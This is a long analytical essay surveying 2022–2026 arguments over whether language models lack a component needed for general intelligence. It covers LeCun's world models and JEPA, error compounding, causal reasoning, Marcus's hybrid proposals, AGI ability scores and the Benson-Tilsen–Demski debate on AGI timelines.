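On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised Block's objection that a large enough lookup table could pass any such test. He added that background knowledge should affect what we infer from behaviour. A quick look is normally enough to recognise real fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people have been working on convincing imitations. This is a fair point against judging models exactly as we judge people. It is also a reason to examine their mechanisms, and the mechanisms that researchers have found so far are not lookup tables.

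Salvaggio (2026) makes a related argument in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He says it is circular to treat thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought, because engineers build language models to produce text that looks thoughtful. In his view, passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. He makes an exception for code, because a program either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

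The exception covers more than he suggests. Anyone can check a proof, a route or the number of legs on an ant, however thoughtful the text sounds. His objection is strongest for tasks such as consoling a lonely person, which can't be checked this way. He also describes the model as shuffling words into plausible order, but that doesn't explain why replacing an unspoken "spider" with "ant" should change the model's answer from 8 to 6.

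Gary Marcus and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro published a short reply in Nature and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the comment redefines AGI, which originally required reliable performance under novel conditions. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had not seen before, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly.

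Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is better evidence than the pigeons, because it identifies a difference in how the ratings came about and shows when that difference matters. But further training might reduce the difference, and they don't show that it couldn't.

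Keller and Eisenmann think much of this debate rests on the assumption that a system either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it completely. If that were true, a single type of failure would prove the ability absent. They point out that such abilities vary considerably among people. Isolated failures therefore don't prove that a system lacks an ability, but this doesn't mean that every difference is one of degree. Something that varies by degree can still have a real threshold, as a nuclear pile does.

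One example concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds an opaque bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the right answer is that the person expects chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, still answered that the person would expect chocolate, and Ullman concluded that models probably have no theory of mind. Such errors are much what Bender and Koller would expect from a system trained only on text, but many of them disappeared when other researchers added a little text explaining what a transparent bag allows a person to see.

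## Proposals to add a missing component, 2022–2026

Many critics of language models name a part whose absence would explain failures such as the transparent bag, and propose to build it. Their main candidates are a world model for planning, causal reasoning, explicit symbols, and mental faculties separate from language. This view is more hopeful than belief in an undiscovered principle, because engineers can start work on a part that someone has described.

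### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the most detailed proposal while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of examples and trials. LeCun thinks the teenager already has a world model, and knows, for instance, that a car may skid on snow. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six modules of his design:

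- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what will happen next, including the results of possible actions.
- The cost module reduces a state to one number for how bad it is. One part of it is fixed, such as a penalty for damage, and a trained part called the critic predicts later costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
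- Short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

Suppose a car approaches an intersection, and its world model predicts a 1% chance that another car won't stop. If a collision costs 1,000 and slowing down costs 1, driving on has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the actor slows down. For longer plans, it looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

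C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, C is the cost and Pred is the world model. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. LeCun (2023) describes a chatbot of this kind in *Objective-Driven AI*. The planner would decide the content of an answer, and a language model, as one component of the system, would only put it into words.

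LeCun's plan is more developed in some parts than in others. More than half of the 2022 paper concerns the world model, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, and Meta AI admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to train the configurator. That is a serious gap, because the configurator has to recognise what matters in an unfamiliar task. Anyone who believes in a missing principle could say that LeCun has named it without explaining it.

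### Predicting a state instead of raw data

LeCun's world model learns largely from video, which is hard to predict in detail. A video might show one car and 1,000 leaves blowing in the wind. If each leaf adds 1 to the prediction error whatever the network does, and ignoring the car's motion adds 4, learning how cars move reduces the error only from 1,004 to 1,000.

His solution is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which works as follows:

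1. An encoder turns a piece of video, x, into a list of numbers, s_x. Another encoder turns the next piece, y, into s_y.
2. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. It also gets a variable z, which stands for whatever x leaves open, such as which way the car will turn.
3. Training reduces the distance D between the estimate and s_y:

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The network never has to reproduce the video, so the encoders can leave out the leaves. But if both encoders always produced zeros, every prediction would be perfect while carrying no information about the video. Training therefore also pushes each number to vary from one example to another and to carry different information from the others. It also limits the information in z, which could otherwise contain the answer.

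In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using the model could pick up and move objects it had never seen, a result also described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. The task is much simpler than driving, but the result shows that a system can plan with predicted states.

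This case for JEPA is about sensor data. LeCun accepts in his slides that predicting raw data works for text, and his company, AMI Labs, calls the results for language "astonishingly successful". Text comes in discrete tokens, so a model can assign a probability to each possible token, and writers have already left out most of the unpredictable detail. JEPA's advantage on video therefore counts against language models only if general intelligence has to come from video or something like it.

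### Whether errors compound

LeCun also has an argument about text itself. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-token answer has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of being correct. LeCun concludes in his 2023 slides that language models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

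The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only some tokens matter much. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If only those tokens, 45 in a 500-token answer, carried the 1% risk, the answer would be right 64% of the time. But they made no measurements of their own, and a token can spoil an answer without depending on distant context.

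*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats the inability to take back an early error as the main weakness of generating text token by token. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, and this ability to recover matters more. Reinforcement learning rewards such corrections when they lead to the right answer.

Errors influence one another, which can make models less reliable than LeCun's formula implies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then showed them one word at a time and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, even the best model in one comparison had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, though it almost never failed on the first. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns,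 the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this.

Models may make more errors after a first one because they learned to continue text in a way that matches the text so far. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so 37 × 48 must end in 6. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models often got the last digit wrong after writing the earlier digits themselves, and did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may detect its earlier errors and then make more.

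Reasoning models largely escaped the effect in Sinha and colleagues' tests. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around to find the number of steps a model can complete half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

With a 1% error rate per step, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With a 0.1% error rate, it has the same chance of completing 693. So even on LeCun's assumptions, a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model do much longer tasks.

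Checks from outside can reduce errors further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. They used a separate call to a model for each move and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

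pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the whole solution has a 99% chance of being perfect. The actual system made no errors, even with fairly small models. But people had divided up the task beforehand, and voting doesn't help when the most popular answer is wrong.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defends a weaker form of LeCun's argument. He derives that errors accumulate faster when distant parts of an answer depend closely on one another, and that periodic correction by a perfect checker can limit this accumulation. He also finds a ceiling on reliability that applies to every architecture, so replacing language models with JEPA would not raise it. If there are 10 bits of uncertainty about the right answer and the question resolves only 8, the ceiling is 80%.

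Longer reasoning and outside checks have reduced the problem without the redesign LeCun called for. His formula is still a fair warning about long answers that nobody checks, but it doesn't prove that language models must be unreliable.

### AMI Labs and other companies

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded the Paris-based AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research and couldn't release a product within three months the way a typical start-up might.

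Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* described a change of tone at the launch, where world models were now presented as a path that complements language models. LeCun himself has conceded less. He accepts that language models are getting very good at code, but he told Wired that this would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he was still calling language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026.

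Outsiders have little evidence by which to judge AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the idea of predicting abstract states, but showed that current models are brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September TechCrunch story on how much world-model developers, including AMI Labs, keep secret.

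Other companies use the term "world model" for different things. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, generates complete three-dimensional scenes, as VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* explains, whereas JEPA avoids reproducing such detail. Inc. Russia reports that the chip maker AMD has announced plans to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of research on language models. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. The investments show that rich and well-informed people doubt language models will be enough, but they are not evidence about which part is missing.

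### One spectrum from tokens to states

In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that language models and world models are not mutually exclusive. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how actions change states. In a language model, he argues, the state is the text so far, the action is choosing the next token, and the rule is to append that token to the text. If the state is "47 + 85 = 1" and the action is "3", the next state is "47 + 85 = 13".

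The definition is too broad to show much, because it also covers a table of sums that prints its answers digit by digit. Dubois notes that the rule for changing states is trivial here and that all the knowledge lies in the choice of token. His better evidence is Othello-GPT, which learned to represent a board from moves alone.

He then arranges existing methods in a sequence:

| What the network predicts | Training data |
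|---|---|
| The next token | Text |
| Several tokens ahead | Text |
| A summary of the text to come | Text |
| Its own next internal state | Text |
| The state of the world after an action (JEPA) | Observations paired with actions |

The first four are similar, and developers can move between them while keeping their text and most of their network. Dubois estimates that at the last step the data shrink from about 10¹³ tokens to about 10⁹ samples, and nobody knows which type of network would suit the task. He calls this the "true break", although he also says that the path involves no discontinuous jump.

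The shortage of data may be less severe than Dubois thinks, since V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of recordings with actions after learning from ordinary video. But its training started from video, so it doesn't establish a continuous path from language models. To do that, someone would have to start with a language model and reach the last row by incremental changes, and Dubois cites no such experiment.

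### Seeing, doing and imagining

LeCun's planner needs to know what its actions would cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long argued that no amount of passive observation supplies such knowledge, and in 2018 he dismissed the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. He distinguishes three levels of question:

- Association: do people who exercise sleep better?
- Intervention: would people sleep better if we made them exercise?
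- Counterfactuals: would this person, who exercised and slept well, have slept badly without the exercise?

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of people exercise and sleep well, 40% do neither, 10% only exercise and 10% only sleep well. Two causal models fit these figures exactly. In one, half of people exercise, and exercise raises the chance of good sleep from 20% to 80%. In the other, half sleep well for unrelated reasons, and good sleep raises the chance of exercise from 20% to 80%. Now make everyone exercise. Writing do(exercise) for this intervention,

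P(sleep well | do(exercise)) = 0.8 in the first model, and 0.5 in the second

More survey data of the same kind would not help, because both models predict the same survey.

Similarly, experiments can't always answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second.

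Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in 2020 that such examples are typical. For almost every causal model, in a precise mathematical sense, the answers at one level don't determine all the answers at the next. Additional assumptions can supply missing answers. If we know that people exercised before they slept, we can rule out that night's sleep as a cause of the exercise, though a third factor, such as a quiet day at work, could still have caused both.

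### Causal knowledge from text and from action

The theorem does not confine a language model to association, even though the model trains on a fixed body of text and changes nothing in the world during training. The theorem is about observations of the variables themselves, and text also includes reports of experiments on them. A single sentence reporting that researchers assigned people to exercise at random, and that 80% then slept well, is enough to rule out the second model of the survey.

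In 2023 Emre Kıçıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right 97% of the time, more often than programs that analysed the measurements. It could draw on what people had written about the variables, and it may have seen the test before. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed this help by giving the variables arbitrary labels and telling models only which ones correlated. The models they tested did little better than guessing. Further training improved their scores, but the gain disappeared when the wording or the labels changed.

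Moritz Willig, Matej Zečević and colleagues for this reason called language models "causal parrots" that may recite causal facts without being able to work out new ones. However, a learner may also pick up how to find causes by reading about other people's experiments. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2023 that networks trained only on records of an expert's experiments could later run their own experiments and use the results, even on causal structures the records had not covered. Trained models also often intervene, as when GPT-6 Astra pressed keys in the ARC games to see what they did.

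Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also at DeepMind, proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned causal structure if it keeps making good decisions when conditions change. The core of the proof is that an observer can recover the agent's knowledge from its choices. In a simplified version, the agent bets on how people will sleep after we make them exercise. A correct bet on good sleep pays 1 and a correct bet on bad sleep pays b. A good bettor with p as the probability of good sleep switches sides when

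p × 1 = (1 − p) × b

A switch at b = 4 implies p = 0.8, and one at b = 1 implies p = 0.5, so we can tell from the bets which of the two causal models the agent uses. Richens and Everitt change the environment instead of the payments, and make enough changes to reconstruct the whole causal model.

Their theorem supports Pearl's view that causal knowledge is necessary, but not the idea that it needs its own component. Any system that adapts well enough has this knowledge, even if no one designed a component for it. The theorem does not establish whether language models adapt well enough. The taxi networks did not, since they lost a third of their valid routes when 1% of streets closed.

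### Marcus's hybrid

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks need symbols, and in particular variables, which can stand for anything. One of his examples is a network that learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones during training, such as 0100 and 1010. Asked to copy 1111, it answers 1110, because the last digit was always 0. A person would assume that the rule is to copy x, whatever x may be. (The training examples fit both rules, so the network's mistake is to prefer the odder one.)

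In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed combining neural networks with operations on variables, a large store of explicit knowledge, tools for reasoning over it, and models of how things work that the system updates as events unfold. Some later systems look much like the first part of this plan. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by alternating between two components:

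1. A program with explicit rules derives everything it can from the given diagram.
2. If that doesn't yield a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line.
3. The program tries again with the addition.

Chatbots now also run code, and in July 2025 Marcus wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated hybrid AI. He is right that developers came to rely on symbolic tools that many advocates of pure scaling had treated as unnecessary. A proof checker is especially useful because it rejects a wrong step, however convincing the surrounding text sounds. Its results can also be used in reinforcement learning to improve the network itself.

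Marcus's stronger claim, that networks can't handle variables without built-in symbols, has held up less well. Lake and Baroni's transformer is evidence against it, and so is a mechanism that Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. Trained transformers contain parts that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, even in a random sequence. This is close to a rule that applies to any x, and the models learned it through ordinary training. In July 2025, a week after Marcus's article, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without a proof checker.

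The tools also differ in how much of the problem they leave to the network. A calculator supplies the rule for addition, but when a model writes a program to solve a new problem, the model has to find the solution and the computer only carries it out reliably. Marcus's hybrid has therefore turned out to be good engineering, but its success doesn't show that symbols are what separates language models from general intelligence.

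### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience offers another reason to look for separate parts. In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, the use of language to do things in the world. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, world knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation. They thought language models had largely mastered formal competence but were still patchy at functional competence.

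Language and reasoning depend on different areas of the brain. The areas that respond to sentences respond little to arithmetic, logic puzzles or computer code. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still calculate or play chess. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three such men who could solve sums with brackets and tell a subtraction from its reverse, but could not use grammar to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence. LeCun makes a similar comparison in his slides, where he likens language models at best to two of the brain's language areas and asks where the prefrontal cortex is.

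The evidence shows that people can think without much language. A network trained on language might still learn to think, because people used thought as well as language to produce the text it has to predict. Mahowald and colleagues expect a system with human-like abilities to need separate mechanisms for language and thought, but say that developers could either build the separation in or let it emerge from training.

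Some separation between language and reasoning evidently arises in language models without anyone designing it. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a test from neuroscience to 18 language models, comparing their activity on sentences and on strings of non-words. They found a small set of units that responded mainly to language, and switching these off damaged the models' language far more than switching off random units. Anthropic's researchers found roughly the converse in Claude, which stayed mostly fluent when they suppressed the components it uses for unspoken reasoning. Neither study shows that a model has everything the brain has.

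### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors, including Marcus, turned the idea of separate faculties into a score in October 2025. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of what intelligence tests measure. Each ability counts for 10 points:

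| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which means that neither could lastingly learn from its experience with a user. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that developers can hide such a gap, for example by putting everything the model should remember into a very long prompt. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system with full marks for everything except storing memories would get 90% despite having a kind of amnesia.

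The equal weights are a convention, and because vision and hearing are included, even a brilliant text-only system couldn't exceed 80%. The scores also predate the models of 2026. Still, proponents of the add-on view can use the table to see where the largest gaps were and how large they were.

### Whether a checklist can reveal a missing principle

A list of abilities sorts failures by task, but one cause can produce failures on many tasks. For example, a checklist for addition might have ten items, from sums of one-digit numbers to sums of ten-digit numbers. The table of 10,000 sums from the start of the dispute would pass the first two items and score 20%. The checklist would show eight missing abilities, and an engineer could respond by adding eight larger tables. But all eight failures occur because the system doesn't carry, and carrying isn't on the list.

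If one principle lay behind general intelligence, we might expect scores on different abilities to rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists have used the term in this sense since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40% to 60% usual among people. On a slightly different set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived.

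The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats his results as provisional. The shares could also be high simply because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so their scores would rise together even if developers had improved each ability separately. A common factor in people's scores doesn't require a single cause either. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that one appears whenever each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

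Changes in the scores over time are more informative than the list itself. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while storing memories stayed at 0. Whatever OpenAI did to improve the first two evidently didn't improve the third, which suggests that lasting memory needs something different. But the score doesn't show whether a better store of notes would be enough or whether the model would need a new way of learning.

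## The argument that the missing piece is not an add-on, 2023–2026

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is usually a mistake to assume that a model's shortcoming can be fixed by adding the missing part, such as attaching a memory to a model that scores zero for storing memories. He made his case in July 2023 in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* and defended it two years later in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety.

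By AGI he means a system that could change the world the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out.

### The argument in steps

Benson-Tilsen summed up his position for Demski roughly like this:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. (His examples of ideas on this scale include universal computation and gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains neural networks.)
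2. A system doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by default.
3. We have no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we don't know how many are missing or how long it will take to find them.
5. So we should spread our forecasts for AGI over decades instead of concentrating them on the next few years.

In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, with a median estimate of around 2075. In the debate he put the chance that the large laboratories' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. Demski had given 50% and 60% for about the same period.

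Demski accepted the first two steps but denied that a long wait follows from them. He argued that almost everything in the modern world looks wildly improbable if we start from loose steel, but a bridge becomes quite likely once people have the steel and want a bridge. Benson-Tilsen agreed that builders make a great difference. He replied that we can't predict they will finish within a few years unless we know what a first bridge requires and how much of that they already understand. Most of the dispute is therefore about step 3.

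### Seeing no obstacle is not having a design

People who expect AGI soon often tell Benson-Tilsen that the old obstacles have been overcome and that they can't see any new ones. In *Views on when AGI comes*, he answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing prevents it from doing so. An engineer can show how a bridge will carry its load, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for AGI.

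Some people reply that so many researchers are looking for the missing ideas that someone will find them. He calls this reply an accounting mistake if it is meant to show that we already have the ideas. The reply is a forecast about future research and has to include the time that research will take.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders have succeeded for thousands of years with almost no understanding of what goes on inside an animal. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders select among animals that evolution has already made functional, whereas AI developers have no such starting point.

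That answer is weaker for language models than for most software. A pretrained network has learned many skills from human text, and reinforcement learning then selects among its attempts. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the text contains what matters most. Hardly anyone has written about how they think, apart from a few mathematicians such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard. Published work leaves out the false starts and the half-formed ideas that its author dropped after a second, so the training text contains the results of discovery but little of the process.

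Reasoning models partly get around this, because their long workings include false starts. These workings provide a record of discovery that people never wrote down, but only for problems whose answers a program can check.

### A working example is not the full-strength version

Benson-Tilsen has heard many claims of the form "we just need X", where X is memory, self-play, continual learning or something else. He objects in *Views on when AGI comes* that X covers both a simple version that already works and a powerful version that nobody knows how to build.

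His main example is self-play as used by DeepMind's AlphaZero, which he thinks lacks some ideas about learning that children's play contains. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, which gave it unlimited practice that got harder as it improved. Evolution could be described as self-play on a huge scale, since animals compete with other evolving animals, so we may seem to have the method that produced human intelligence already. But AlphaZero plays a copy of itself under fixed rules that determine who has won, while children make up games, change the rules halfway through and decide for themselves what counts as winning.

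The simple version might still grow into the powerful one. Early transformers were a simple version of today's, and much of the improvement came from size. But anyone who says "we just need X" should be able to explain which version they mean and why the existing version would lead to it.

### Two lessons from one success

Step 3 seems to conflict with language models' ability to hold conversations and write programs, tasks that people had assumed would take general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this success should raise our estimate of how intelligent the models are, but he thinks people forget that it should also lower our estimate of how much general intelligence those tasks needed.

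Suppose that someone in 2015 is 90% sure that writing a good essay takes general intelligence, and gives a 1% chance that a certain future system will have it. If the task turns out not to need general intelligence, they think a system without it has an even chance of writing good essays. The system then writes good essays. By Bayes' rule:

P(system has general intelligence) = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

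The estimate has risen from 1% to 17%, but the probability that essays never needed general intelligence has risen from 10% to about 85%. The first change could be larger with other starting figures, so the calculation doesn't settle the question, but it does show why both estimates have to change.

In a later comment, he made the same point with search engines. Someone who saw a computer produce a fine poem after a few keystrokes, and didn't know that a person had written it, would think the computer had made an enormous leap. Search engines were a real advance in what computers could do for people, but it would have been a mistake to extrapolate from them to computers that write poetry. He thinks "capability" is often too vague a category to extrapolate, because it mixes things that have different causes.

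He told Demski that extending the trend in AI is like seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

Demski was surprised by language models because he had expected such fluent conversation to come with more understanding. He thinks the rest may simply take longer, as it did with the first aeroplanes and cars.

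### Copying a concept and forming one

Benson-Tilsen's candidate for what the models lack is originary concept formation, which means arriving at a concept oneself instead of taking it over from someone else. The concept doesn't have to be new to the world. In the debate with Demski he gives the example of a child who learns what a chair is:

1. The child sits on things, climbs them, pushes them about and sees other people use them.
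2. From this the child comes to think of chairs as a kind of thing, largely without help.
3. Later the child learns that other people call this kind of thing a "chair".

He says a language model does only something like the last step. It picks up a concept that people have already formed and reflected in their sentences. A child's concept grew out of dealing with chairs, so the child can rework it, for instance by treating a tree stump as a chair on a walk. He describes a model's concepts as fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways, but it doesn't adapt them to situations that its training text didn't cover.

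A study of infants provides evidence for the second step. In 1993 Paul Quinn and colleagues showed pictures of cats to infants three to four months old. The infants later looked longer at a dog than at another cat, so they had apparently formed a category that excluded dogs, long before they knew the words "cat" and "dog".

The claim about machines is too strong. The Othello network developed its internal board, and the small network trained on clock-style addition developed its method. Neither copied these from anyone, so both networks are originary by his definition. But the Othello network needed millions of games, and it formed its representation during training, by changing its parameters. His argument is more convincing if it is about how quickly a system can form a concept, and whether it can still do so when it encounters something new after training.

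### Repairing faults one at a time

Demski agreed with much of this description. In his experience, a language model explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory to something textbooks don't cover. He suspected training was partly to blame, because it rewards models for giving users what they ask for, even when the right answer is that the model has no proof.

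Mateusz Bagiński, who attended an earlier live discussion between the two, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Each time someone names a fault in language models, Demski suggests a repair, but he should expect more faults that nobody has named yet.

Demski replies that developers can work this way when they are trying to make an AI more capable. They can fail, look at what went wrong and try again as often as they like, so they don't need a general theory of intelligence before they start. Someone trying to make a very powerful AI safe, by contrast, may get only one chance.

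Bagiński answered that the faults may share a cause that the repairs don't address, as when an engineer keeps adding sums to an addition table that lacks the rule for carrying. Demski thought developers might discover the cause by noticing a pattern in the faults. The engineer might notice after a few thousand sums that the same ten digits keep behaving the same way. Retrying works well if the faults lead people towards the principle, but developers have little reason to look for one if a benchmark gives credit for every added sum.

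### A little creativity, or none

Demski also denies that models are wholly uncreative. He cites a 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, although no training example contained it. In another version, the model learned only the distances from an unnamed city to other cities, and could then identify the city as Paris.

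Benson-Tilsen thinks this shows a model attaching a label to a concept it already had, like the child learning the word "chair". That reading is fair for Paris, which the model knew well, but less clear for a function, because a model might have to combine familiar operations into a rule it had never seen. Demski complained that if creativity always means whatever models can't do yet, no result could ever count as creative. He thinks creativity has several aspects, most of them matters of degree, so a system with a little can gain more through larger size and better training.

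### Whether uncreative systems could speed up the search

Even if models have no creativity, Demski thinks they could help people find what is missing. Researchers have far more ideas about intelligence than they have time to try. A professor's plan for a whole artificial mind may take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI systems could do that work in a few weeks, people could test every neglected idea in the field and combine the good ones. The systems would not even need insights of their own, as long as they could draw together everything people already know and work out what follows from it, which Demski calls the "deductive closure" of that knowledge.

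Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will speed up the relevant research but doubts it will more than double the pace. In his view, most people never have the kind of idea he has in mind, a genius has a few after long struggle, and ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He also thinks the large laboratories are mostly working on something else, so speeding up their work makes little difference.

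A simple formula shows what they disagree about. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/f)

If writing code and running experiments takes half the time, and AI makes that half 100 times as fast, research goes 1.98 times as fast. Benson-Tilsen's limit of about two thus corresponds to research in which thinking takes the other half. For Demski's 30 years to shrink to three weeks, the thinking that AI can't speed up must take less than three weeks. His example is probably exaggerated, since people also change their plans as they learn from what they build. But even a fivefold speedup would matter a great deal, and it would only require that AI could do four fifths of the work almost instantly.

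### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Demski said one result in particular had moved him away from Benson-Tilsen's view. In the BabyLM Challenge, which a group of language researchers has run since 2023, entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The main track allows 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by the age of 13, and a smaller track allows 10 million. Much of the text is speech, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, or around 7 billion words, and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

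The winning model in 2023 used a modified transformer and went through its training text hundreds of times. Its combined score for grammar, language understanding and generalisation was higher than that of a Llama 2 model trained on about two trillion tokens. The best entry in 2024 combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. No entry that also learned from images beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text, and the best results again came from changes to the training task or the network.

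Demski once thought transformers needed so much data because they had to memorise many cases where a person would learn one general rule. But small research groups have trained models to GPT-2's level of language on a small amount of text, which should not have been possible if he was right. He therefore thinks a large laboratory might reach GPT-4's level with a human amount of data if it tried.

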